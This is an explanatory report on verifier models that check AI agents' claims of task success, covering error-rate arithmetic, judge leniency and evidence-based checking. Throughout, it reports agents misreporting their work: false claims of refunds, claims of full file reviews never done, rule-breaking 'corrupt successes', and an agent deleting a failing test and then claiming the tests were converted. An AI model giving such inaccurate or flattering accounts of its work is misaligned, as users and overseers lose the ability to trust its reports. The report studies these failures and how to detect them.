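# Verifier models that check an AI agent's claim of success: design, rejection thresholds and the cost of false rejections

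## What a verifier decides, and the two ways it can be wrong

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by taking actions, such as searching databases, editing files, filling in web forms or running commands. The agent finishes by writing a message that usually reports success, but this report is often wrong. A verifier is a separate model, or a system of several models, that checks the report against evidence and accepts or rejects it.

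Suppose a customer asks an online shop to refund an order. The shop's agent looks up the order, then asks the payment system to issue the refund. Each such request to outside software is a tool call, which returns a result for the agent to read. The payment system returns an error because the card has expired, but the agent replies "refund processed" anyway. That reply is a completion claim, a statement that the agent has done what the customer asked. (Some agents make the claim by writing "success" into a status field.) The trace, which many papers call the trajectory, is the record of the run, with the agent's messages, its tool calls, their results and any screenshots. The final state is whatever the agent left behind in files, databases and settings. Here the trace contains an error message and the final state contains no refund, so the completion claim is false. *From Confident Closing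 to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes a similar case from a simulated airline, whose agent reported a "refund of $686 processed to your card" when the database had no record of one.

### Verifiers and hand-written tests

A few lines of code could settle the refund case by looking for the order in the table of refunds. Many benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing agents) work this way. WebArena, a collection of 812 tasks on websites modelled on real ones, pairs each task with its own test. But someone has to write each test by hand. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) add in *Agentic Reward Modeling* that fixed checks work poorly for open-ended tasks and for tasks with several valid solutions. For example, it is hard to write a test for "plan me a quiet weekend in Lisbon".

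*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) defines a verifier as a function that takes a goal and a trace and returns a score, which in the simplest case is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A verifier needs no task-specific code. The verifier in *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) can also abstain when the evidence doesn't settle whether the agent succeeded. The designer sets the rejection threshold, which is how much support a claim needs before the verifier accepts it.

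A hand-written test can fail correct work or pass faulty work, so a verifier that disagrees with it is not necessarily wrong. Cui and colleagues found that the official scripts for OSWorld-Verified, a set of desktop tasks, fail some correct work, so they had people label the runs again. Their verifier's acceptances were right 79% of the time according to the scripts and 94% according to the people. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of the opposite error. One task asked for a fast program to find the largest eigenvalue of a small matrix, with its eigenvector. The benchmark's correctness tests tried a single random matrix of each size and gave the program full marks. The verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found a matrix on which the program broke the task's stated condition, although that matrix was extreme, with entries around 10²³.

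The two methods have also become less distinct. In *Veritas* (2026), a model writes the checking program, which then runs like any other test.

### What people use verifiers for

One use of a verifier is grading, where its verdicts replace test results or human grading and its mistakes directly affect the published score. Rosset and colleagues compared the WebVoyager benchmark's own judge with their stricter verifier on the same 593 runs by an agent built on GPT-5. The success rate was 91% according to the benchmark's judge and 71% according to their verifier.

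Another use of a verifier is to train the agent. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, collected 737 runs of a phone-operating agent and trained it further on only the steps that a model judged to be progress. Its successes on 52 held-out tasks rose from 8 to 14, compared with 11 when it was trained on the unfiltered data. The verdict can also serve directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, where the agent learns by trial and error. Cui and colleagues did this with a small open model and raised its success rate on OSWorld-Verified from 22.4% to 34.3%, 3.8 points higher than with the next best source of reward.

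Verifiers can also hold work back before a user receives it. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun and colleagues attached their system to a working agent. If the agent tried to stop without a certificate (the verifier's record of what it checked and found), the system sent it back to work, at most three times for each final claim. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the agent solved 73 of 87 tasks with the verifier and 63 without it. It solved 16 tasks only with the verifier and 6 only without it. The researchers ran each task once per condition, so some of these differences will be luck. Runs with the verifier took roughly ten times as long.

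### Four outcomes and three numbers

A completion claim is either true or false, and a verifier that cannot abstain either accepts or rejects it. This gives four possible outcomes, shown here for the refund example.

| | The refund went through (claim true) | There was no refund (claim false) |
|---|---|---|
| **Verifier accepts** | Correct acceptance | False acceptance: the customer waits for money that is not coming |
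| **Verifier rejects** | False rejection: finished work goes back as if it had failed | Correct rejection |

Three numbers describe how often each outcome happens. The base rate *p* is the share of all completion claims that are true. The false acceptance rate *a* is the share of false claims that the verifier accepts, and the false rejection rate *b* is the share of true claims that it rejects. These two rates have different denominators, and neither depends directly on *p*. But someone who sees a rejection usually wants to know how likely it is that the work was in fact done, and that probability does depend on *p*.

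Suppose a verifier with *a* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.20 checks 1,000 claims, of which 600 are true. It accepts 480 of the true claims and rejects 120. Of the 400 false claims, it accepts 40 and rejects 360. So it accepts 520 claims in all, 92% of them true, and rejects 480, of which 25% were true.

If the same verifier checks a better agent, one that makes 900 true claims in 1,000, it rejects 180 of the true claims and 90 of the 100 false ones. Two thirds of those 270 rejections are mistakes. The verifier is as accurate on each kind of claim as before, but it now checks far fewer false claims and many more true ones.

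In general, the share of rejections that are mistakes is

*pb* / (*pb* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)).

With these error rates it passes one half when *p* reaches about 82%. The table adds a weak agent for comparison.

| True claims in 1,000 | Accepted | Acceptances that are right | Rejected | Rejections that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 205 | 59% | 795 | 4% |
| 600 | 520 | 92% | 480 | 25% |
| 900 | 730 | 99% | 270 | 67% |

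When the agent is weak, almost all of the verifier's rejections are correct, but its acceptances are unreliable. The reverse is true when the agent is strong. As the agent improves, a larger share of rejections are mistakes, unless *b* falls along with the agent's failure rate. If 900 of 1,000 claims are true, *b* would have to drop from 20% to about 3% to keep wrong rejections at a quarter of all rejections.

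Real verifiers do not have fixed error rates, since a better agent produces different successes and different failures. Even so, measurements show that a larger share of rejections can be wrong when the agent is better. Cui and colleagues ran one verifier on a strong agent and a weak one and compared its verdicts with human labels. Their precision, recall and accuracy figures imply that the strong agent completed about 65% of its runs and the weak one about 31%. The verifier rejected about 5% of the strong agent's successful runs and 10% of the weak agent's. Yet about 9% of its rejections were wrong for the strong agent, compared with only 4% for the weak one.

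Advani's data have a higher success rate. Of the customer-service runs that either succeeded or falsely claimed success, about 93% succeeded. A small text classifier flagged the most suspicious tenth of these runs and caught 72% of the false claims. Half of its flags were false alarms, so *b* was only about 5%.

### Opposite names for the same error

The meanings of "false positive" and "false negative" vary between the original papers because they depend on which outcome an author calls "positive". Rosset and colleagues treat success as positive, so their false positive is a failed run that the verifier accepted. They report a false positive rate of 0.01 and a false negative rate of 0.32 on one set of 140 runs, which means *a* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.32. Advani is looking for failures and treats failure as positive, so a false positive is a success wrongly flagged as a failure.

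Precision and recall also change meaning depending on whether a rejection or an acceptance counts as a positive. Advani's precision of 50% means that half of the rejections were right. The 94% reported by Cui and colleagues means that 94% of the acceptances were right, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

In *VeriCUA*, Sun and colleagues count every abstention as a failure verdict when they compute their scores. Their verifier's recall of 60% on a set of scientific software tasks therefore implies *b* = 0.40, but that 40% includes good runs on which the verifier abstained.

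From here on, this report uses "false acceptance" and "false rejection" instead of the papers' own labels, because these terms name the verdict and so don't depend on which class a paper calls positive.

### A short history, 2024 to 2026

The first verifiers for web agents judged a finished run in one or two calls to a model. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gave the task, the agent's answer and the screenshots of the run to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that reads images, and asked whether the agent had succeeded. On 300 tasks, GPT-4V agreed with human labels 85.3% of the time when it saw every screenshot and 75.3% when it saw only the last one. With every screenshot, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.70. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) still used this protocol, with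 a newer model and the final 15 screenshots, so that its results would be comparable with earlier ones.

A few months after *WebVoyager*, Pan and colleagues compared two kinds of judge with WebArena's hand-written tests. In most experiments the judge was given the instruction, the list of actions and the last screenshot. A single call to GPT-4V agreed with the tests on 80.6% of runs. A two-stage judge, in which one model described the screenshot and GPT-4 then gave the verdict, agreed on 82.1%. The agent succeeded only about 15% of the time, so a judge that rejected every run would have agreed on roughly 84%. A reader can therefore infer little about *a* or *b* from a single agreement figure. The verdicts were still informative. When the agent used them to decide whether to retry a task, its success rate rose by up to 29% in relative terms.

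*Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, October 2024) used an agent as the judge. It mapped the files of a software project, located and read the ones relevant to each requirement, and then ruled on whether the requirement was met. Zhuge and colleagues tested it on 55 programming tasks with a total of 365 requirements, comparing its rulings with a consensus that three experts reached after 86.5 hours of work. The agent judge matched the consensus about 90% of the time, and a plain model judge matched it about 70% of the time. Most of the gain came from finding the relevant files. For one of the systems it graded, the agent judge matched the consensus on 65% of requirements with only the module that makes the final ruling, and on 90% with the modules that map, locate and read files added. Zhuge and colleagues warned that unmet requirements were much more common than met ones, which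 inflates the score of any judge that tends to rule requirements unmet.

Several verifiers from 2026 also inspect the environment themselves after the agent has stopped. The verifier by Cui and colleagues starts with the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions, goes back to earlier screenshots if those leave doubt, and only then runs commands or operates the machine. The verifier in *VeriCUA*, by Sun and colleagues, reads files, databases and settings, because an edit can appear on the screen without having been saved. *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for judges of this type, has 155 tasks and 516 traces, and agent judges consistently beat plain model judges on it. Another recent verifier, by Rosset and colleagues, uses only the trace and focuses on matching screenshots to requirements.

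The system in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* runs its own tests in the workspace that the agent delivered. Sun and colleagues had it choose among five attempts at each of 36 tasks where some attempts had passed and others had failed. It picked a passing attempt on 30 tasks, while a judge that ran on the same model and read only the trace did so on 24. The scoring probably helped the verifier a little, since a tie for first place counted as a success if any of the tied attempts had passed, and a short scale of verdicts produces more ties than a numerical score. Of the verifier's six misses, two were false acceptances and two were false rejections of the only attempt that had passed. In the other two, it could not run the decisive check.

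## False claims of success, and why a judge that reads the transcript misses them

Opening databases or running tests after every task is slow, and sometimes a verifier has no access to them. It is much easier to give a language model the transcript and ask whether the agent succeeded. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that such judges often accept false claims, in some cases more than half.

### Four kinds of run

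In a false success, the agent reports success although the task failed. One retail agent in the data Advani collected told a customer "your return request has been submitted" when the database contained no return. In an honest failure, the agent admits that the task failed, for instance by writing that it cannot process a refund and will pass the customer to a human. An honest failure contains no claim of success, so a verifier has nothing to reject.

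*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) defines overclaiming as a final response that reports work the agent's transcript shows it did not do. Suppose an agent reviewing a program for security flaws opens half the files, finds the only flaw, and writes that it read every file. The agent has overclaimed even though its result is correct, because it misreported its work.

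An agent can also reach the right final state by breaking the rules. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls this a corrupt success. In one of the paper's cases, an airline customer wanted compensation for a delayed flight and said she was a Gold member. The agent looked up her profile, which listed her as a regular member, but then passed her to a human colleague with a note describing her as a Gold member. The benchmark gave the run full marks because it checked only that the agent had looked up the profile and left the database unchanged. A colleague who trusted the note might have paid her compensation she was not entitled to.

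A test of the final state catches false successes, but it passes corrupt successes and cannot detect overclaiming when the result is right. To find corrupt successes, a verifier has to compare the agent's actions with the rules, and to find overclaiming, it has to compare the agent's report with those actions. A run can belong to more than one category. The agent that wrote "refund processed" after the payment system had returned an error both falsely claimed success and overclaimed.

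### How common false claims are

Advani analysed 9,876 runs on tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. The runs came from eight model families, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The benchmark checks the final state of the database, and 1,730 runs failed that check. On airline and retail tasks, agents falsely claimed success in 45% to 48% of the failures, or about one in ten of all runs. On telecom tasks, they did so in only 3% of failures. This may be because the simulated customer in telecom can check the state of the system independently, but Advani treats that explanation as a hypothesis, since telecom is the only such domain and had only 15 false successes.

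Advani sorted the failures by searching the agent's last message for two lists of phrases. One list contains claims of completion, such as "successfully" and "has been", and the other contains admissions and handovers, such as "I cannot" and "shall I proceed". A message that matched only the first list counted as a false success, and one that matched only the second counted as an honest failure. The remaining 21% matched both lists or neither, and Advani called them ambiguous. A person also labelled 200 of the runs and agreed with the phrase lists on 91.5% of them (kappa 0.86). This sample left out the ambiguous runs, some of which may also be false successes.

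The rate varied between models, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but Advani found that in its false successes it mostly used this reasoning to argue that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

The other benchmark in the study is AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps such as email, payments and music. These agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so Advani could label the runs without looking at the agents' language. Of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, 75.8% were recorded as "success". This figure leaves out runs with no recorded status, whereas the tau2-bench figures include ambiguous runs. Excluding the ambiguous runs raises the airline figure to about 54% and the retail figure to about 63%, so the gap between the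 benchmarks is smaller than it looks. The AppWorld agents also ran on older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder), so their rate is a poor guide to current agents.

Newer models still make false claims of success, at least with robots. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 robot tasks, such as solving the Tower of Hanoi or inserting a graphics card. The agent had to decide when it was finished, and a separate program scored the outcome. Claude Opus 5.5 claimed completion at the end of 82.1% of its failed attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 70.9%. Many of these failures were visible in the final camera frames. A fresh judge that saw only those frames recognised 70.2% of Claude's false claims and 80.9% of GPT-6 Astra's. These two figures cover only false claims and don't measure how many true claims such a judge would reject.

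### Overclaiming in file reviews and in real use

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench to study overclaiming. Each of its five tasks asks an agent to review a set of files, for example to audit a billing service for security flaws or check a collection of mathematical proofs. All the files fit within the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), and nothing in the environment is broken. The researchers ran twelve models, mostly 20 times per task, and used the record of tool calls to work out which files each agent had read. They counted a file as read if even one line found only in that file had reached the agent.

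Even so, agents left at least one file completely unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The final report was misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete runs. It explicitly claimed a full review in 52.8% of them, did not mention the gap in another 27.5%, and admitted it in the rest. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Some models misled mostly by omission. Grok-4.6 explicitly claimed a full review in only 10% of its incomplete runs but failed to mention the gap in 66%.

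Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in each set of files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted the gap missed even more (77%), but their users at least knew that the review was incomplete. In a separate experiment, the researchers required agents to hand parts of the review to subagents, which are further copies of a model that each work on part of a task. More of these runs covered every file, but the agents were no more honest when they reported on incomplete reviews.

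These rates should not be applied to agent work in general. Smyth and colleagues made the file sets large and spread the evidence for each defect across several files, partly because simpler sets did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. They suggest that the behaviour arises because training rewards reports that look complete, since a grader who cannot see the work may prefer a confident summary to one that admits gaps. They did not test this explanation, but they note that OpenAI gave a similar one for false claims by its o3 model.

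Rates are much lower in ordinary use if one counts only the worst cases. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports a study by the research organisation Transluce of 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work. A judge built on Claude Opus 5 collected the agent's claims in each session and looked for evidence behind them. It flagged a session for "overselling" if the user would think the work was better than the evidence supported. In one session, the agent deleted a failing test and then announced that it had converted the integration tests.

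A session counted as severe if the misreporting was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting untested code into production. GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against each severe verdict and could overturn it. Transluce found severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions but only 0.1% of its own, or roughly 1% overall. Overselling of any degree appeared in 34.7% of the SWE-chat sessions and 5.7% of Transluce's own. Many of these cases are minor, such as an agent listing a new menu link under "Verified working" although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. However, the study probably misses some false impressions that agents created by leaving things out, because the judge would have to search the whole transcript for something that never happened.

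Corrupt success may be the most common kind, but this depends on how strict the rules are. Cao and colleagues used tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, and had GPT-5 judge each successful run on six points, including whether the agent followed company policy, described the policy correctly and respected the customer's wishes. Between 27% and 78% of the successes failed on at least one point. GPT-5, tested as an agent, was at the low end. Mistral-Large-3 was at the high end, and its success rate on retail tasks fell from 68% to 16% when corrupt successes were excluded. The researchers checked all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks by hand and confirmed about 95% of them.

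However, they did not weight the violations by severity, so an agent that says an 11 pm flight leaves at 5 pm fails in the same way as one that leaves out an exception to a rule. Some successes were also accidents of the benchmark. One agent correctly refused to cancel or change a ticket, then offered to book a new one, and the customer agreed. The simulation ended before the agent could make the booking, and the agent got full marks because the database had not changed. If it had made the booking, which the airline's policy allowed, the benchmark would have failed it.

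### How judges did on false successes

Advani tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini as judges. Each judge read runs from tau2-bench, answered whether the agent had completed the task, and gave its confidence. Advani turned these answers into a suspicion score and used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the score separated about 95 false successes from about 105 true ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not depend on the base rate or the rejection threshold.

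Advani tried five prompts with each judge. Three differed in what the judge saw: the whole transcript, the transcript without the agent's last message, or only the customer's requests and the tool calls with their results. The other two gave the judge the whole transcript and told it either to go through a checklist or to work through the run turn by turn. The highest score from any combination of judge and prompt was 0.64, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached when it did not see the last message.

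With samples of this size, a judge that guessed at random would usually score between 0.42 and 0.58. Every score by the other four judges falls within that range, so there is no clear evidence that they could detect false successes. Small differences between prompts could easily be due to chance for the same reason.

Advani also gave three of the judges the benchmark's task specification, including the list of expected actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.63 with the specification and 0.58 with the same prompt without it, while GPT-4o's score rose slightly and Llama's did not improve. This is perhaps the most surprising result, because the judges could have compared the expected actions with the actual ones. It suggests that missing task information was not the main problem.

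The ceiling of 0.65 applies only to these five judges and these prompts, and a current model might well do better. None of the five was among the strongest models of 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest and best of them, came out in September 2025, and GPT-4o dates from 2024.

### What the judges may take for success

Advani's explanation is that judges treat confident closing language, which agents use in a false success, as evidence that the agent completed the task. To test this, Advani compared false successes with honest failures. A good judge should score the two about the same, since both are failures, but the judges gave the false successes much lower failure scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges scored runs with completion language 0.27 to 0.36 lower than runs with failure language.

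The comparison shows that judges respond to what the agent writes, but in an honest failure the agent admits that it failed, and a judge can reasonably use that admission. Hiding the closing message is a more direct test. This helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 a little (from 0.58 to 0.64) and did little for the other judges. Removing everything the agent wrote left all five judges between 0.48 and 0.61. If confident language were the whole problem, they should have done much better without it. The reasoning an agent writes as it works can also sway a judge, even when the actions are the same.

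In AppWorld the agents write no closing message, and Advani hypothesizes that judges there treat a long and varied series of actions as a sign of success. The judges saw only the names of the agent's calls to its apps and, in some cases, the task. GPT-4o reached an AUROC of 0.54 at best, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 0.27 and 0.37, well below chance. But all 200 runs had failed, half as false successes and half as honest failures. A perfect judge would have rejected every run with full confidence and scored 0.5, so the test gives little information about whether a judge can tell failure from success.

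Mohammadi (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *trajectory-judge*. A scripted agent handles refund requests correctly in six steps, and a program inserts a single fault into a copy of the run. For example, the agent might issue the correct refund without first checking whether the customer is eligible. Four of the six types of fault leave the final reply to the customer unchanged. The judge was Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model.

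When the judge saw only the request and the reply, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults of these four types, but it flagged the matching fault-free runs just as often because its input was identical. When the same model saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 fault-free runs. When it saw the steps but had to judge only the reply, the gap between its flag rates on faulty and fault-free runs was 69 percentage points, compared with 100 when it had to check every step.

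So a judge that reads the transcript can find a fault if the transcript shows it and the judge looks for it. Advani's turn-by-turn prompt brought no such improvement, probably because the task was harder. Mohammadi's runs are short, the judge has the written procedure, and each fault breaks that procedure at one definite step. Even Mohammadi's careful judge did not reliably check what the agent told the customer. In 50 runs, the program added one of four invented promises to the agent's reply. The judge flagged one of these promises every time it appeared, but flagged the other three in only one of 42 runs.

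### A classifier that counts words

Advani also trained simple text classifiers to recognise false successes. The main one counts words and pairs of words in a run, gives more weight to those that are rare across runs, and feeds the result into a set of decision trees. It reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data. It takes about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a judge.

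When the best judge flagged the most suspicious tenth of the runs, it found 13% of the false successes, and 42% of the runs it flagged were false alarms. The corresponding figures for the classifier, mentioned earlier, were 72% and 50%. The 13% and the 72% are not directly comparable because false successes were much more common in the judge's test set. The recall and precision figures imply that they made up about 45% of the runs in that set, compared with about 7% in the classifier's. If 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags only a tenth of the runs can find at most 22% of the false successes.

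Comparing the flags with a random selection does not remove this problem. The judge's flags contained about 1.3 times as many false successes as a random tenth would have, and the classifier's about seven times as many. But 45% of the runs in the judge's test set were false successes, so even a perfect judge could not have exceeded about 2.2 times. AUROC does not depend on the mix of runs, and the classifier still scored clearly higher on it, at 0.83 compared with 0.64 for the best judge.

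When Advani removed the closing message from the training text, the classifier's AUROC fell only from 0.93 to 0.92 on randomly split data, so the rest of the transcript carries most of the same information. The test was needed because the classifier could have learned only to recognise the phrases that Advani had used to label the runs. Every false success contains one of those phrases by definition, while a true success need not.

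The classifier has a bigger weakness: it depends on the vocabulary of its domain. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, AUROC averaged about 0.67. A simpler linear version recovered to 0.83 with 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain. A company could use such a classifier to choose runs for a person to review, but it would first need labelled runs of its own. Advani does not recommend either method for rejecting work without human review.

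### Agreement bias

Judges that look at screenshots are also too lenient. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) calls this agreement bias, a tendency to approve whatever the agent did. The researchers had models judge about 1,300 runs from OSWorld and VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks that involve images. The judge saw the screenshots and the agent's actions and chose between success, partial success and failure, with partial success counting as failure. The researchers compared its verdicts with the results of the benchmarks' scripts, after correcting clear errors in the VisualWebArena scripts.

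One of Andrade and colleagues' measures is the average of the judge's verdict minus the reference label, where 1 means success and 0 means failure. A positive value means that the judge overestimates the success rate. For Gemini 2.5 Flash the value was 0.27, so the judge's reported success rate was 27 percentage points above the true one. Across 14 model configurations, the share of failed runs that the judge correctly labelled as failures ranged from 34% for Gemini 2.5 Lite to 78% for GPT-5, while the share of successful runs correctly labelled ranged from 80% to 96%. A judge with these error rates can still look good on a summary score. Andrade and colleagues note that their judge was already among the best on AgentRewardBench, a benchmark for judges of web agents.

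The bias appeared even though the judges did not read the agent's prose, so confident language cannot be the only cause of leniency. It also appeared when the judge and the agent came from different model families. In the cases that Andrade and colleagues examined, the judge often wrote a chain of reasoning that justified the agent's mistakes. One agent, told to buy the cheapest product of a certain type, took the first search result without sorting by price, and the judge approved. On VisualWebArena, the judge recognised 36% of the failures when it could answer only "success" or "failure", compared with 47% when it could also answer "partial success".

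A common way to make a model more reliable is to ask it several times and take the most frequent answer. This works if the model is right more often than not and its mistakes are random. If a judge is right about a particular failed run 70% of the time, a majority of nine independent votes will be right about 90% of the time. But voting makes the result worse when the judge is usually wrong. If it is right about another failed run only 30% of the time, the majority will be right only about 10% of the time.

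Andrade and colleagues' judge was right 48% of the time when it gave a single answer on failed runs from VisualWebArena. Having it vote with eight answers barely changed the share of failures it recognised, which went from 47% to 48% on VisualWebArena and from 63% to 62% on OSWorld. Mohammadi also found no measurable gain from a majority of three answers.

### Describing success before seeing the run

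Andrade and colleagues propose a two-step remedy. The model first receives only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes what a good run would look like. For the shopping task, it might write that the agent should sort the results by price or compare several products. It then receives the whole run and judges it with that description at hand. The idea is that models can describe what success requires but don't apply this well once they are shown a plausible run.

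Results were worse when the model wrote the description and the verdict in a single step, because it tended to fit its criteria to the run it was judging.

The method made every judge stricter. The table shows four of them, where *a* is again the false acceptance rate and *b* the false rejection rate.

| Judge | *a*, one step | *a*, two steps | *b*, one step | *b*, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
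| GPT-4.1 Mini | 60% | 35% | 4% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 24% | 6% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 22% | 10% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 13% | 14% | 15% |

GPT-4.1 Mini improved most, and GPT-5, which was already the strictest of the four, improved least. With two steps, GPT-5 still accepted about one failed run in eight. Using two steps also raised the false rejection rate, which doubled for the two weakest judges in the table. Some of these rejections are debatable. For example, if an agent buys the first search result and it happens to be the cheapest product, the benchmark's script counts the purchase as a success, but the stricter judge rejects it because the agent never compared prices. Whether a verifier should reject a lucky success like this depends on how the verdict will be used.

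Andrade and colleagues also tested whether the stricter judge was more useful in practice. They had a judge review the agent's work whenever the agent tried to stop, and send it back with feedback if the task seemed incomplete. On VisualWebArena, the agent completed 45% of tasks without a judge, 46% with the one-step judge and 54% with the two-step judge. With the two-step judge, the system used about 2.2 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as the agent alone. On OSWorld, where the judge also reviewed the work every five actions, the agent completed 22% of tasks without a judge, 24% with the one-step judge and 27% with the two-step judge.

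## What counts as evidence that the work was done

A stricter judge does not help if the record of the run lacks the evidence needed to check the claim. For example, a user might ask an agent to change the time of a meeting in a note from 3 pm to 4 pm. The agent opens the note, types the new time and reports that it has updated the note. The last screenshot shows "4 pm", but the agent never saved the edit. A judge that reads the whole transcript and looks at every screenshot has little reason to reject this run, but a verifier that opens the file does, because the file still has the old time.

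### What an observation can prove

*VeriCUA* (Sun et al.) distinguishes asserted evidence, which is what the agent said, intended or attempted, from attested evidence, which is an observation of the result. If an agent reports "I've updated the note", that message is asserted evidence. The log entry for typing the update is also asserted, because it records an attempt that may have failed. A screenshot taken after the typing and the content of the file are both attested.

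Timing matters because some recordings store the screen as it was before each action and others as it was after. In the first kind, the frame stored with "press Save" shows the note before the agent pressed the button. VeriCUA therefore requires the dataset's recording convention, and it counts a frame from before an action as only asserted evidence of that action's result.

Attested evidence can also be volatile or persistent. The contents of a window or the clipboard are volatile, since they can vanish when the program closes. Files, database records and stored settings are persistent. The test programs in *ComponentBench* (2026), a benchmark of small interface tasks, apply the same distinction by not counting a selection until the agent has pressed the form's Apply or Save button, if the task requires it.

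| Observation | Kind of evidence | What it proves about the note |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's message that it updated the note | Asserted | The agent reported success |
| The log entry for the typing | Asserted | The agent attempted the edit |
| A screenshot from before the typing | Asserted, as evidence of the edit | The note had the old time at that point |
| A screenshot from after the typing | Attested, volatile | The new time appeared in the editor |
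| The file, read after the run | Attested, persistent | Which time the program saved |

A screenshot may not show whether a file was saved or how its contents were produced. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) point out in *StateAct* that a spreadsheet cell looks the same whether it contains a formula or a typed number. *OpenComputer* (2026), which builds test programs for desktop software, also finds many conditions for success in application data that no screenshot shows. The file is not always the better source, though, because a verifier has to look at a chart to judge whether it is readable.

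### The trace, the final state and the state before the run

When an agent writes a note about a meeting, the file shows what the note contains, but only the trace can show whether the agent looked up the meeting time or guessed it. Sun and colleagues' *Agent-as-a-Verifier* applies this distinction by labeling each check according to whether recorded tool calls can settle it or the verifier must examine the delivered files. If a check requires the files, recorded calls can neither confirm nor refute it.

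A trace also contains attested evidence, because the results of tool calls come from outside the agent. These results can still mislead, for example when a tool returns a success status with a response that does not answer the request, the problem addressed in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026). For tools that write data, the paper proposes checking that a later read returns what the agent wrote, but it did not test this check.

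A verifier can also read the state too early. Some systems take a while to show a change, so an immediate check may find the old value even though the agent did the work. The checks in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) can therefore return "unknown" as well as "true" or "false", and can reread the state until the system settles.

Sometimes the verifier also needs to know the state before the run. If a note already had the right time, the final state is correct even though the agent did nothing. *Task-State Governance* (2026) therefore requires visible evidence that the agent made the change, and checks that fields the agent should have left alone still have their old values. On Android tasks, Sun and colleagues record the apps' storage before the agent starts. If the user asked for one video, the verifier also needs the starting state to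 establish that exactly one new video exists.

### How VeriCUA reaches a verdict

Sun and colleagues published VeriCUA in October 2026. It can run online, with access to the machine as the agent left it, or offline, with only a recording. The steps below describe the online version, using the note as the example.

VeriCUA first looks at the installed programs, their folders and the structure of their databases to find where the notes program keeps its data. A verifier that skips this step may look in the wrong place. This happened on scientific software with one of the study's baselines, a checking script that a model writes without inspecting the application's data.

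The model then writes a rubric of separate requirements and marks each one as hard (necessary for success) or soft. Every hard requirement must come from the user's request. The folder VeriCUA found is only a place to look, so a note in another folder does not fail for that reason alone.

Next, the model chooses how to check each requirement. It can inspect the screen, for example by taking a new screenshot or enlarging part of an image, or it can use code to read a file or query a database. Where possible, it prepares two checks for each hard requirement, using different sources. Each check consists of a few reads and a condition that their results must meet. A program evaluates simple conditions, and a model evaluates those that need interpretation. If the results don't show whether a requirement was met, the model chooses further checks.

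VeriCUA reads data using only a fixed list of read-only commands. It also compares digests (short fingerprints) of the stored data it inspects, taken before and after the checks, to make sure the checks didn't change it.

The model then writes its findings and cites a check for each one. The surrounding software, not the model, records which command ran and whether its source was persistent or volatile, so the model cannot present a screenshot as a reading of the file. If the model cites a check that never ran, the software rejects the citation.

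Finally, fixed rules combine the findings:

- A requirement is met if at least one attested, persistent observation confirms it.
- A requirement is unmet if two separate checks refute it.
- Any other requirement is unknown.
- The run succeeds if all hard requirements are met and fails if any is unmet. Otherwise, VeriCUA abstains.

A screenshot showing "4 pm" cannot confirm that the program saved the edit, because the screen can show a change that hasn't been saved. If the file still contains the old time, that counts as one refutation, and VeriCUA rejects the agent's claim if a second check also refutes it. The same findings always produce the same verdict under a given set of rules, so a designer can change the rules and recompute old verdicts without rerunning the checks.

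The offline version of VeriCUA makes up to three passes through the recording, searching forward for support and backward for refutations. It counts a requirement as met only if every completed pass finds attested support. If the task remains unresolved, VeriCUA uses the verdict that a model gave in a single call before the search began.

### What the agent's own message is good for

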